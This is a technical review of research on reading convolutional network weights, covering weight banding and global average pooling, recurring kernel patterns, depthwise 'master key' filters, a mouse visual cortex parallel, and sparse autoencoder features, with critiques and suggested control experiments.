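The closest biological parallel is in the primary visual cortex of mice, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons. (This is Zhiwei Ding, not the Ding who helped develop semi-NMF.) They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all excite it strongly. When they showed such images to the mice the next day, the neurons responded at about 75% of the level for their single best image, compared with the model's prediction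 of about 85%.

For many neurons, one part of the 20 images always contained the same pattern, while the other part could contain any piece of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it with new images that combined the fixed part with random pieces of the texture, and these drove the real neurons at 86% of the level of the original 20. Images made entirely of texture reached only 31%.

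The two parts also tended to differ in frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the texture part contained higher frequencies in about 77% and the fixed part did in about 5%. The researchers also took photographs of birds, replaced the bird and the background with different stripes, and ran the images through their model. Almost all the model's neurons responded most strongly to an image with a boundary in it. For 39% of them, the boundary was a difference in frequency alone, and for another 38% it was a difference in both frequency and orientation.

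Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors and may be a feature that biological and artificial vision share. The comparison is reasonable for what the neurons respond to, but the low-frequency side of a mouse neuron requires a particular pattern, while the LF-factor responds to low frequencies much more generally. Also, the experiment with striped birds was run only in the model, which is itself a convolutional network and might be biased towards the features that such networks tend to learn. However, the generated images stayed similar when the researchers switched to a different model architecture.

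The mouse results don't yet provide evidence about how the neurons are built. The researchers used a map of connections between neurons, reconstructed with an electron microscope, to compare 19 input neurons with their 570 targets. They found that the targets tend to be more tolerant of changes in the image. Finding the equivalent of an HF-factor would require identifying most of the inputs to a single bipartite neuron and what each input responds to. Ding and colleagues expect more complete reconstructions to allow tests of how several inputs jointly produce the two parts.

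## Horizontal bands in the last convolutional layer

The researchers had to know which neurons were high-low frequency detectors before they could factor them together. One-sided NMF can also give a rough first look at every neuron in a layer without such knowledge. A small picture shows each neuron's three spatial factors in red, green and blue. In the 5×5 branch of mixed5b, at the end of InceptionV1, the picture condenses a neuron's 20,800 expanded weights into 25 coloured pixels, and the pictures for all 128 neurons in the branch fit on one screen.

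The pictures can show that a whole layer looks odd, even though they don't show what a neuron's inputs are. In *Visualizing Weights*, the pictures of eight neurons from mixed5b all consist of horizontal stripes, unlike those from mixed4d.

*Weight Banding*, published in April 2021, reports horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet. The weights change from row to row but hardly at all along a row. Ludwig Schubert, one of the circuits researchers, found the stripes by accident and thought they were a bug. The researchers sorted pictures of the weights by similarity to make groups of similar neurons easier to see. The pattern stands out because so many neurons share it, not because any single weight is unusual. The stripes aren't always perfect, and in some neurons the middle one is heavier in the centre.

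### What global average pooling removes

The proposed explanation concerns the step that follows the last convolution in many modern networks. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over all positions. With a 7×7 grid of positions $q$, neuron $o$ contributes a single number to the rest of the network:

$$\bar y_o=\frac{1}{49}\sum_q y_o(q)$$

*Network In Network* (2013) proposed this averaging as a replacement for fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every channel at every position. Averaging has no weights to train, so this step can't overfit (fit the training images so closely that it does worse on new ones). It also "sums out the spatial information", which makes the network less sensitive to where an object is.

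The researchers hypothesize that the bands preserve some of the information about position that the network is about to lose. Photographs have a consistent up and down, with sky usually above ground, but a photograph of a dog still looks plausible when flipped left to right. The vertical arrangement is therefore more useful to record than the horizontal one.

A made-up neuron shows how a convolution can do this. Its input is a column of seven positions, with one channel for car windows and one for wheels. The neuron has a weight of 1 for windows one row up, a weight of 1 for wheels one row down, and a bias of −1. An upright car has its windows in row 3 and its wheels in row 5, and an upside-down car has them swapped.

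| Average over the column | Upright car | Upside-down car |
|---|---|---|
| Windows channel | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Wheels channel | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Neuron without its ReLU | −5/7 | −5/7 |
| Neuron with its ReLU | 1/7 | 0 |

The average measures how often windows appear above wheels only because of the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the average would not depend on how the weights are arranged, except for effects at the edges, as with the signals of singular vectors.

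This neuron records relative position (what is above what within its window), not absolute position (how high the car is in the photograph). The article doesn't always separate the two. It describes the bands as encoding relative vertical position, but its comparison with AlexNet is about absolute position. AlexNet feeds its convolutional output into a fully connected layer whose weights vary strongly with height in the image.

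### Retraining a simplified network

To find out what causes the bands, the researchers built a small network and changed one thing at a time. The network has six groups of convolutions separated by L2 pooling layers, which replace the values in each small window with the square root of the sum of their squares. Global average pooling then reduces the last layer, 5b, to 512 numbers, and a fully connected layer turns these into 1,001 outputs. They trained the network on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet for 90 passes (epochs). It reliably developed bands in 5b, and usually in the two layers before it.

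| Change | Weights in the fully connected layer | Bands in 5b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 million | Horizontal |
| Images rotated by 90° | 0.5 million | Vertical |
| No pooling before the fully connected layer | 25.1 million | None |
| Averaging along each row only | 3.6 million | None, but clear bands in 5a |

They also tried other modifications that left the bands in place.

The rotation is the cleanest of these experiments because a network's arithmetic can leave spatial patterns in its weights regardless of the images. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving zero padding, the border of zeros that lets a kernel reach the edge of its input. In layers whose kernels move two steps at a time, the padding can affect only the top and left sides, which makes the kernels lopsided. Such an artefact would have stayed in place when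 the images were rotated, but the bands rotated too, so they depend on the images.

It is less clear which property of the images matters. People often mirror training images at random, which makes the difference between left and right useless to the network, whatever the photographs contain. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that mirroring made average kernels more symmetric, so it does affect the weights. Mirroring the images before rotating them would also favour vertical bands. Training without mirroring would separate the two explanations. A run that also turned images upside down at random would be useful, since the hypothesis implies that the bands should then disappear.

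The effect of removing the pooling is harder to interpret because the fully connected layer then receives every position separately but also has 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted. Perhaps orderly weights in 5b are less useful to a network that can memorize its training images. One could check this by keeping all 25.1 million weights and shuffling the 49 positions at random for each image. The network then couldn't rely on position, so if the hypothesis is right, the bands should return.

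Averaging along each row discards horizontal position but preserves vertical position. The last layer therefore no longer needs bands, and they disappeared from it. But 5a had bands like those in the original 5b, which surprised the researchers. The hypothesis does not obviously explain them, since the fully connected layer can now distinguish top from bottom without them. Saying that the bands moved may also be misleading, because the unmodified network usually had some in 5a already.

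### Three standard architectures and the VGG19 exception

The researchers then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch, once on rotated images and once without the pooling step. Rotating the images rotated the bands in all three networks. Removing the pooling step eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but VGG19's weights stayed much the same.

VGG19 may be a bigger problem for the hypothesis than a single failed intervention. Standard VGG19 has no global average pooling. Its last pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2×2 window, which leaves a 7×7 grid, and its first fully connected layer has separate weights for all 49 positions. If the researchers used that version, bands developed even though the next trained layer already had access to vertical position, and removing the pooling would have made little difference to that access. However, they label the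 removed step in their VGG19 result as global average pooling, so they may have used a modified version. In that case, the bands survived a change that, under the hypothesis, should have removed them.

The article attributes AlexNet's lack of bands to the lack of a pooling step before the fully connected layers, but the standard AlexNet has a max-pooling step there. VGG19 treats the output of its last convolution in almost the same way, yet it has bands. Depth or something about how the networks were trained might explain the difference.

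Global average pooling therefore seems to encourage banding in networks designed around it, but it is probably not the only cause.

### Seeing the bands without factoring

The researchers used factorization to locate the bands and to produce a picture they could inspect after each training run. The evidence about what causes the bands comes from the retraining, and any other reliable way to detect them would have worked equally well.

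A simple one needs no components. In a perfect horizontal band, all the weights in a row of the kernel are equal, so one can measure how much of a layer's squared weight remains after replacing every weight with the average of its row. For kernels of width $n$, with $i$ the horizontal and $j$ the vertical position, this share is

$$B_{\text{rows}}=\frac{\sum_{j,c,o}\frac1n\big(\sum_i W_{i,j,c,o}\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j,c,o}W_{i,j,c,o}^2}$$

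Perfect bands score 1, and independent random weights with a mean of zero score about $1/n$, which is 0.33 for a 3×3 kernel. A kernel whose weights are all equal also scores 1, so the score is best compared with the same measure for columns. The measure would replace judgments by eye with a figure for each layer and training run, and it would not require choosing a number of components.

The figure could be much lower than it appears from the pictures. A spatial factor is a weighted combination of many channels' maps, and combining maps averages out whatever they don't share. Suppose each map is the same faint stripe plus independent noise, with the stripe accounting for only 10% of the squared weight. In an average of 100 such maps, the stripe accounts for 92%. The picture would look clearly banded even though the individual kernels looked like noise. The three-colour display is therefore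 useful for finding a shared tendency, but not for judging how strong it is.

Averaging over neurons as well can hide the bands. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged all the kernels in each layer of various networks, including VGG and Inception models, and found that the result tends to be symmetric about its centre. This is consistent with banding, because bands in different neurons can cancel out. If one neuron's rows have weights of 1, 0 and −1 from top to bottom and another's have −1, 0 and 1, both are banded, but their average is zero everywhere.

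Measuring the stripes directly would also help to separate their direction from the layer's uniformity, which could have another cause. In *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared 3×3 kernels from 391 trained models and found that those in the last tenth of a network's depth were the most distinctive. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) describe a small network trained on CIFAR-10 whose last-layer kernels collapse into a few patterns repeated throughout the layer, which they link to overfitting. Neither study tests for banding. A collapse like this could make neurons look alike, but it wouldn't explain why the stripes turn when the images are turned.

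### Position before and after pooling

Other research shows that networks record more about position than the bands would suggest. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two ImageNet classifiers and trained a single small convolution to predict each pixel's coordinates from their activations. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true positions on natural photographs:

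| Input to the small convolution | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| VGG16 activations | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-152 activations | 0.93 | 0.95 |

They traced the information to zero padding, which lets a network detect the edges of the image. Vertical position was only slightly easier to recover than horizontal position, so a network with horizontal bands may still encode horizontal position. However, the small convolution used activations from five depths, and some of the position information in them may never reach the classifier.

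Averaging doesn't necessarily destroy position either. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small photographs on a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 that ends in global average pooling to report which cell the photograph was in. It was right every time, even on a 7×7 grid. When they randomly shuffled the averaged channels before a final layer, accuracy on that grid fell to 21%, still well above chance. Accuracy at recognizing the object fell much less, from 82% to 70%. The network evidently encodes position in which channels are active. If one channel responds mainly on the left and another mainly on the right, their averages reveal where the photograph is.

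This makes it more plausible that a last convolutional layer could store vertical arrangement in its channels before the averaging. It also suggests testing the banding hypothesis by factoring the weights of the grid-task network's last convolutional layer, which would take minutes. The grid task requires horizontal position as much as vertical, so if the hypothesis is right, that layer shouldn't prefer horizontal stripes.

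The researchers who studied the banding were unsure whether storing position is good for a network, and wondered whether the network could use its channels better if position information could pass through it another way. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) report in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that position information helps performance on some tasks and hurts it on others.

There is evidence that at least one kind of network performs worse without position information. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* studied a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, ranking 2,048 channels by how much their averages changed when the image was mirrored. Switching off the 500 most sensitive channels lowered the network's score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%. Mirroring identifies channels sensitive to horizontal position, so this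 result provides little evidence about the bands. To test the bands, one could flip the last layer's kernels vertically in one copy of a trained classifier and horizontally in another. If the network uses the bands to track what is above what, the vertical flip should lower accuracy far more than the horizontal flip.

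## Spatial patterns that recur across filters and networks

Horizontal bands are a spatial pattern that many kernels in one layer share. To find out whether kernels also share patterns across many layers and networks, researchers collect many kernels and ignore which channels they connect. An ordinary convolutional layer has one small kernel for each pair of input and output channels, so a single network can supply millions.

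### Principal components of 3×3 kernels

The standard tool for this is principal component analysis (PCA). Each 3×3 kernel becomes a row of nine numbers, which gives the channel-pairs-by-positions unfolding. PCA subtracts the average kernel from every row and applies SVD to what remains:

$$X-\bar X=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad r_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

The rows of $V^{\top}$ are nine orthogonal 3×3 patterns. Every kernel is the average kernel plus a weighted sum of these patterns, and $r_i$ is the share of the variance that pattern $i$ explains.

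Nine patterns always reproduce 3×3 kernels exactly, because a kernel has only nine numbers. Nine kernels with a single 1 in different places would work just as well, so a perfect fit provides no information about a network. The useful measure is the share of the variance that each pattern explains. If the weights are independent random numbers of the same typical size, each pattern explains about 11% of the variance, and which nine patterns PCA returns is a matter of chance. If the first few patterns explain most of the variance, the kernels have shapes in common.

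For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1,464,797,156 kernels from 21,436 layers of 647 public models. The models were trained on 71 datasets for eleven tasks, including classification, segmentation and image generation. Before applying PCA, they divided each kernel by its largest absolute weight so that differences in scale would not affect the result.

The patterns often looked alike across tasks and image types, and the first few consistently explained much more variance than the rest. The main exception was the discriminators of generative adversarial networks, which are trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their variance was spread almost evenly over the nine patterns, much as in an untrained network.

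Gavrikov and Keuper also compared how strongly different sets of kernels use each pattern. Models from the same architectural family barely differed, and retraining a small ResNet from a new random start gave nearly the same distribution. The largest differences involved the first and last tenths of a network's depth.

Some of the similarity between tasks comes from how the sample is made up. Of the 647 models, 355 are ImageNet classifiers, and many models for other tasks contain a classifier as their first stage, as Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge. Pooling the kernels also gives wide layers more weight, because a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 64 times as many kernels as one with 64 of each.

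### Entropy and sparsity

To summarize a layer in one number, Gavrikov and Keuper calculate the entropy of the nine shares:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9} r_i\log_{10} r_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if one pattern explains everything and $\log_{10}9\approx0.95$ if all nine explain the same amount. It averaged 0.69 over all layers and fell with depth from about 0.75 to 0.5. Since $10^H$ is the number of equally strong patterns that would have the same entropy, this is a fall from about 5.6 patterns to 3.2.

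A second measure, sparsity, is the share of a layer's kernels whose weights are all close to zero. It averaged 12%, but was below 1% in more than half of the layers and above 50% in about a tenth. Dividing each kernel by its largest weight gives these near-zero kernels the same influence on the PCA as other kernels, even though they have almost no effect on the network.

Low entropy means that a few spatial patterns describe a layer well, which makes its weights easier to factor. But Gavrikov and Keuper treat very low entropy as a sign of degeneration. When they trained networks much larger than necessary on CIFAR-10, the entropy in the deeper layers fell close to zero because nearly all the kernels were scaled copies of one another. Networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their input kept a higher entropy and had almost no near-zero kernels in their deeper layers. Some of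 the simplicity of deep kernels may therefore come from unused capacity.

The entropy is also less specific than it looks. Suppose the kernels are pure noise, except that neighbouring weights tend to be similar. Adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.63, and each further step across or down multiplies the correlation by 0.63 again. PCA then gives these shares:

| Pattern | Share of variance |
|---|---|
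| Nearly uniform patch | 50% |
| Left-right gradient | 14% |
| Top-bottom gradient | 14% |
| The other six together | 22% |

The entropy of this smooth noise is 0.69, the same as the average for trained layers. A correlation of 0.79 would lower it to 0.5. Perfect horizontal bands would also have low entropy, at most $\log_{10}3\approx0.48$, because they need only three patterns. Entropy therefore doesn't distinguish these cases. The noise example also suggests a mundane reason why PCA finds similar patterns in such different networks. Any large set of smooth kernels without a preferred direction will produce roughly a uniform patch and two gradients, whatever the network uses them for.

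### Layers that filter each channel separately

In an ordinary layer, each neuron can apply a different kernel to every input channel. Many newer networks use depthwise-separable layers instead, which split the work into two steps. The depthwise step applies one kernel to each input channel and keeps the results separate. The pointwise step, a 1×1 convolution, then mixes the channels at each position. Without the non-linear steps, the weight from channel $c$ at position $p$ to neuron $o$ is

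$$W_{p,c,o}=k_c(p)\,m_{c,o}$$

where $k_c$ is the channel's kernel and $m_{c,o}$ is a mixing weight. The designers have thus already separated the spatial patterns from the channels, and a researcher can read the kernels directly from the network.

The split is meant to save computation. With 384 input channels, 384 output channels and 7×7 kernels, an ordinary layer has 7.2 million weights. A depthwise-separable layer has 166,272, with 18,816 in the kernels and 147,456 in the mixing.

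This saving requires all neurons to use the same kernel for a given channel. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 don't meet this requirement, because a conv2d2 channel that responds to fine texture has a differently rotated map for each detector. A depthwise-separable layer could build the same detectors only if several of its input channels carried information about fine texture, each with its own kernel.

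Ordinary layers seem to have a different regularity, in which the kernels of one neuron commonly follow a single "blueprint", scaled differently for each input channel. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) reports this from running PCA separately on the kernels of each neuron in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50. Describing a neuron by its blueprint amounts to factoring its weights with one component, $s_o(p)\,a_o(c)$. The spatial pattern then belongs to the neuron, not to the input channel as in a depthwise-separable layer.

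### Clusters of depthwise kernels

*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) compared randomly chosen kernels from ordinary and depthwise convolutional layers. The ordinary kernels, taken from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, looked like noise, while the depthwise kernels had clear shapes, even in the deepest layers. One plausible reason is that a depthwise kernel has to suit every neuron in the layer at once, so patterns that would help only one neuron tend to average out during training.

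To sort the shapes, the researchers gathered more than a million 7×7 kernels and a similar number of 5×5 ones. They subtracted each kernel's mean, scaled the result to length one and trained an autoencoder to compress it to a single number between 0 and 1. They then decoded 500 evenly spaced numbers to get a spectrum of typical kernels, and marked and named ten intervals in it by eye.

The most common shape has a positive centre and a weakly negative surround, or the reverse. It resembles a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one. Other shapes are positive on one side and negative on the other, like the first derivative of such a shape. Second derivatives, with a stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign, are rarer. The remaining shape is a cross.

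A kernel counted as classified if its cosine with some decoded kernel was at least 0.7. The table gives the results for several networks with 7×7 kernels:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Kernels classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
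| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

These matches are far too close to be chance. For a random 7×7 kernel, a cosine of 0.7 with a given pattern would be about five standard deviations from typical. But 0.7 is a loose threshold for describing a kernel, because a pattern that just meets it explains only 49% of the kernel's squared weight after subtracting the mean.

Babaiee and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks have more recognizable kernels. The table doesn't support this well, since ConvNeXt V2 Huge is the most accurate network in it but has a lower share of recognizable kernels than the three smaller ConvNeXt models. Training the Huge model on a larger version of ImageNet did raise its share, to 92.4%.

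Gaussians and their derivatives describe the patterns least well near the output. In ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, crosses become more frequent with depth, and almost all the common shapes in the last convolutional layer are crosses. The researchers don't know what causes them, though the sum of a horizontal and a vertical Gaussian stripe comes close to their shape. Neither direction dominates in a cross, so these kernels also differ from the horizontal bands in the last layers of older networks.

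Some recurring shapes may not come from the images. In almost all the networks with 5×5 kernels, the researchers found solid squares that were always in the same corner for a given network. They suspect this happens because a centred square doesn't fit well in such a small kernel. The lopsided zero padding that Alsallakh and colleagues described might be another cause.

The method also didn't work well for 3×3 kernels. The researchers used K-means instead and found similar centred and one-sided shapes in MobileNetV3.

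### Eight "master key" filters

The same group, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, then went further in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*. They proposed that depthwise kernels tend towards general-purpose sets that don't depend on the dataset, the architecture or the depth of the layer. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), they reduced these to a single set of eight kernels.

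Their test replaces every kernel $f$ in a trained network with the closest match of the form $a f'+b$, where $f'$ is one of a few candidate patterns. If $f'$ has mean zero and length one, the best $a$ is the dot product of $f$ and $f'$, and the best $b$ is the average weight in $f$. The rest of the network stays the same, with no retraining.

They began with 50 candidates, evenly spaced along the autoencoder's line, and removed them one at a time from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, always choosing the one whose removal cost the least accuracy. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. They then added four close variants of each of the best ten and repeated the search, which ended with eight. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after replacement:

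| Candidate patterns | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original kernels) | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 evenly spaced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Replacing all 49,632 kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Huge with versions of eight patterns lowers accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points. The patterns also transfer to HorNet, which has a different architecture and was not used to find them. Accuracy after replacement is much better evidence than a count of classified kernels, because it measures how the network performs with the simplified weights.

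However, the random patterns are a weak control because eight patterns of noise resemble hardly any smooth kernel, so networks that use them barely work. Even ten evenly spaced patterns that look like real kernels reduce the ConvNeXt networks to between 1% and 23%, so a set can fail because it lacks one important shape. Comparing against eight K-means averages or eight smooth random patterns would be fairer, and could show whether these eight are special or whether other well-spread sets work as well.

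There are effectively nine patterns, because adding the number $b$ to all 49 weights of a kernel mixes in a flat 7×7 patch. Babaiee and colleagues call $b$ a learnable bias, but it adds a multiple of the local sum of the input, which varies across the image, while an ordinary bias adds the same constant everywhere.

### Training with frozen kernels

They also set the kernels to the eight patterns and froze them while training the rest of the network. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training and 82.9% for ordinary training after an extra stage of pretraining. HorNet Tiny reached 81.8% instead of 82.3%.

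The kernels are a tiny part of the network, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 kernels with 49 weights each, or about 325,000 of its 28 million weights. Freezing them fixes just over 1% of the weights and leaves the channel mixing free to adapt. The experiment has no version with frozen kernels of another kind, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on these particular shapes.

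Results on small datasets better show whether the patterns are useful. With 3,680 training photographs of cats and dogs, a small ConvNeXt network reached 36.3% accuracy with ordinary training, 56.0% with depthwise kernels copied from an ImageNet model, and 66.4% with the eight frozen patterns. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the frozen patterns did slightly worse than ordinary training (96.3% against 96.9%). Good fixed kernels seem to help most when there is too little data to learn them.

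### Idealized versions of the eight patterns

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) tries to replace the learned shapes with formulas. It uses scale-space theory, which studies how an image changes with increasing blur. Under a few assumptions, such as that all places are treated alike and that blurring never creates new detail, the theory identifies Gaussian blur and its derivatives as the natural filters for a first stage of vision. Lindeberg and colleagues ask whether the same filters describe every layer of a trained network.

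Their models combine a discrete version of Gaussian blur with differences between nearby positions. The last column shows how many of the 6,624 kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny they assigned to each type:

| Filters | Idealized form | Share of kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Slight blur, then the difference between a position and one neighbour | 10% |
| 5–6 | More blur, then the difference between neighbours on opposite sides | 13% |
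| 7 | Sharpening, which exaggerates the difference between a position and its surroundings | 14% |
| 8 | Slight blur | 63% |

The blur in the most common type has a standard deviation of about 0.6 pixels, so roughly half of the total weight is on the central position and most of the rest is on its four direct neighbours. Apart from the flat patch that $b$ adds, much of the network's spatial filtering therefore passes a channel on almost unchanged.

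Filters 1 to 4 can be combined to compute second derivatives, so they are less redundant beside filters 5 and 6 than they look. In one dimension, the differences with the right and left neighbours are (0, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). Half their sum is (−½, 0, ½), the difference between the two sides. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, −2, 1), a second derivative. This may be why the eight filters include no second derivative. Lindeberg and colleagues caution that the network adds the outputs of kernels applied to different channels, not the kernels themselves, so the combination works only if those channels carry similar information.

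The fit is good for some filters and poor for others. A filter that takes a horizontal difference should ignore vertical changes in brightness, but filter 2 responds to them at nearly 30% of the strength of its main response. The estimated amount of blur for filters 1 to 6 also depends noticeably on the fitting method. Lindeberg and colleagues compared six methods by inserting the resulting filters into ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. The best method matched how widely the weights of each filter spread around its centre, and the table uses its results together with those for the learned patterns:

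| Kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | Inserted without retraining | Frozen during training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all trainable | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Eight learned patterns | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Eight idealized patterns | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Idealized, with trainable blur | – | 82.6% |

(The two figures for the original kernels come from separately trained networks.)

Lindeberg and colleagues emphasize the right-hand column and conclude that idealized filters approximate the learned ones very well. The left-hand column tests that conclusion better. There, replacing the learned patterns with formulas lowers accuracy by another 11 percentage points, so the details that the formulas leave out matter to the trained network. The right-hand column shows that a network can work well with the formulas once its other weights have adapted, as in the six-colour experiment by Denton and colleagues.

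The frozen network also used information from trained networks. Lindeberg and colleagues chose each kernel's type by classifying the kernels of a fully trained network, and they initialized the other weights from a pretrained model. A useful control would be to shuffle the eight types among the channels of each layer and train from random weights. If accuracy stayed at 82.5%, the network would need only these shapes, regardless of which channel had which.

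### The same pattern on different channels

The shared patterns describe how a layer compares nearby places, but the feature it detects also depends on the channel being compared, so the kernels alone can't identify it. A left-right gradient applied to a brightness channel detects vertical edges. The same kernel gives a high-low frequency detector when applied to a channel that measures fine texture minus smoothness, and it finds the border between coloured and grey areas when applied to a colour channel.

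Even the direction a neuron prefers can depend on the mixing. If two channels carry the same texture contrast $z$, and one has a left-right gradient kernel $\partial_x$ while the other has a top-bottom one $\partial_y$, a neuron can combine them as

$$\cos\varphi\;\partial_x z+\sin\varphi\;\partial_y z$$

to respond most to a change in the direction $\varphi$. Two kernels are therefore enough for a whole family of rotated detectors. The angle appears only in the mixing weights, and no kernel in the layer has to point in that direction.

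Measurements of activations support the same point. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) compared units in a 26-layer depthwise-separable ResNet with a set of labelled visual concepts. In layers 18, 20 and 22, some units after the depthwise step detected objects or object parts. A single small kernel can't recognize an object, so most of that information must already have been in the channel it filtered. If deep kernels are mostly slight blurs, as in ConvNeXt, an object detector and a texture detector may well have the same kernel.

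This limits what the master key hypothesis implies about specialization. Babaiee and colleagues present it as a challenge to the common view that deeper layers become more specific to their classes, but their evidence concerns the spatial kernels. A layer could use the same eight patterns as every other network and still mix its channels in a way that is useful only for telling dog breeds apart.

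The patterns can still make a depthwise-separable layer easier to read. Suppose a researcher labels each input channel with the type $t$ of its kernel and leaves out the flat patch. If $f_t$ is the pattern for that type, the weights become

$$W_{p,c,o}\approx\sum_{t=1}^{8} f_t(p)\,a_{t,o}(c)$$

where $a_{t,o}(c)$ is the mixing weight times the kernel's scale for channels of type $t$, and zero for all others. This reverses the arrangement in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, where the neurons share their channel factors and each has its own spatial maps. Here they share eight spatial factors, and each neuron has its own channel factors. In the layer with 384 channels, a neuron's 18,816 expanded weights shrink to 384 signed numbers in eight groups, such as the channels it blurs and the channels it compares from left to right. To say what the neuron detects, the researcher still has to find out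 what those 384 channels respond to.

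## Limits of weight factors, and methods that respond to them

It is hard to work out what 384 channels respond to, even when each has a single meaning. Factoring the weights can make this harder, because a component may combine inputs that mean different things. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges this drawback and two others. Components don't line up with a network's activation functions, which act on one neuron at a time. And if every neuron has its own components, it is difficult to combine them into an explanation of the whole network.

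Sparse autoencoders, bilinear layers and parameter decomposition are each relevant to one of these problems. Researchers developed all three mainly for other purposes, and much of the work concerns language models or toy networks.

### Components with several meanings

A component can become polysemantic in two ways. Its channels may each have several meanings, or the neuron may use channels with different meanings in the same way, as the boundary detector mixed3b 345 does with high-low frequency detectors for opposite directions. Sparse autoencoders help when the channels themselves are the problem. They describe the activations $x$ at one place in the image as a sum of learned features:

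$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The direction $d_i$ has one number per channel and gives the mix of channels that represents feature $i$. The amount $f_i(x)$ is positive or zero, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimizes the difference between the two sides plus a penalty on the amounts. The penalty keeps most of the amounts at zero.

Suppose one channel responds to cats and cars, and another only to cars. If the cat feature has the direction (1, 0) and the car feature (1, 1), activations of (3, 2) represent one unit of the cat feature and two of the car feature. A weight from the first channel applies to both cats and cars, while a weight from the cat feature applies only to cats.

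Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, reports several cases in which features were easier to interpret than neurons. Neuron 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Neuron 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve detectors and a leftover double-curve feature. In two more training runs with higher penalties, the leftover feature became weaker and the single-curve ones stronger, so the leftover feature may have been a failure of the autoencoder.

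Gorton also tested features on synthetic curves and found detectors for orientations that no single neuron covers. Gorton chose all of these examples and believes they are typical, but doesn't try to show this systematically.

For mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton trained each autoencoder on one branch, expecting most features to stay within a branch. A later experiment on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights in the 5×5 branch. Finding the weights of such a feature requires combining several weight tensors with different kernel sizes.

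More recent work on vision models puts more emphasis on testing features by experiment. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) pairs each feature with example photographs and a direction that a researcher can manipulate to see how the model responds. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two kinds of ablation. One blurs the part of a photograph where a feature is most active and compares the effect with that of blurring a random part. The other suppresses the feature inside the network.

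### Weights between features

Given autoencoders for two successive layers, a researcher can rewrite the weights between the layers in terms of features:

$$\widetilde W_{p,a,b}=\sum_{c,o} d_a(c)\;W_{p,c,o}\;e_b(o)$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ in the earlier layer, and $e_b$ gives the proportions in which the later autoencoder combines the channels to detect feature $b$. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* quotes a version of this formula without the kernel positions. Like expanded weights, the new table leaves out a ReLU, and a researcher can unfold and factor the table in the same ways.

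No published study appears to have factored such a table for a convolutional network. *Uncovering Branch specialization* traces its circuits by ablation instead. The closest work is on language models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) interprets features from the weights without activation data and checks its claims by removing features, but it doesn't use a factorization into channel and spatial factors.

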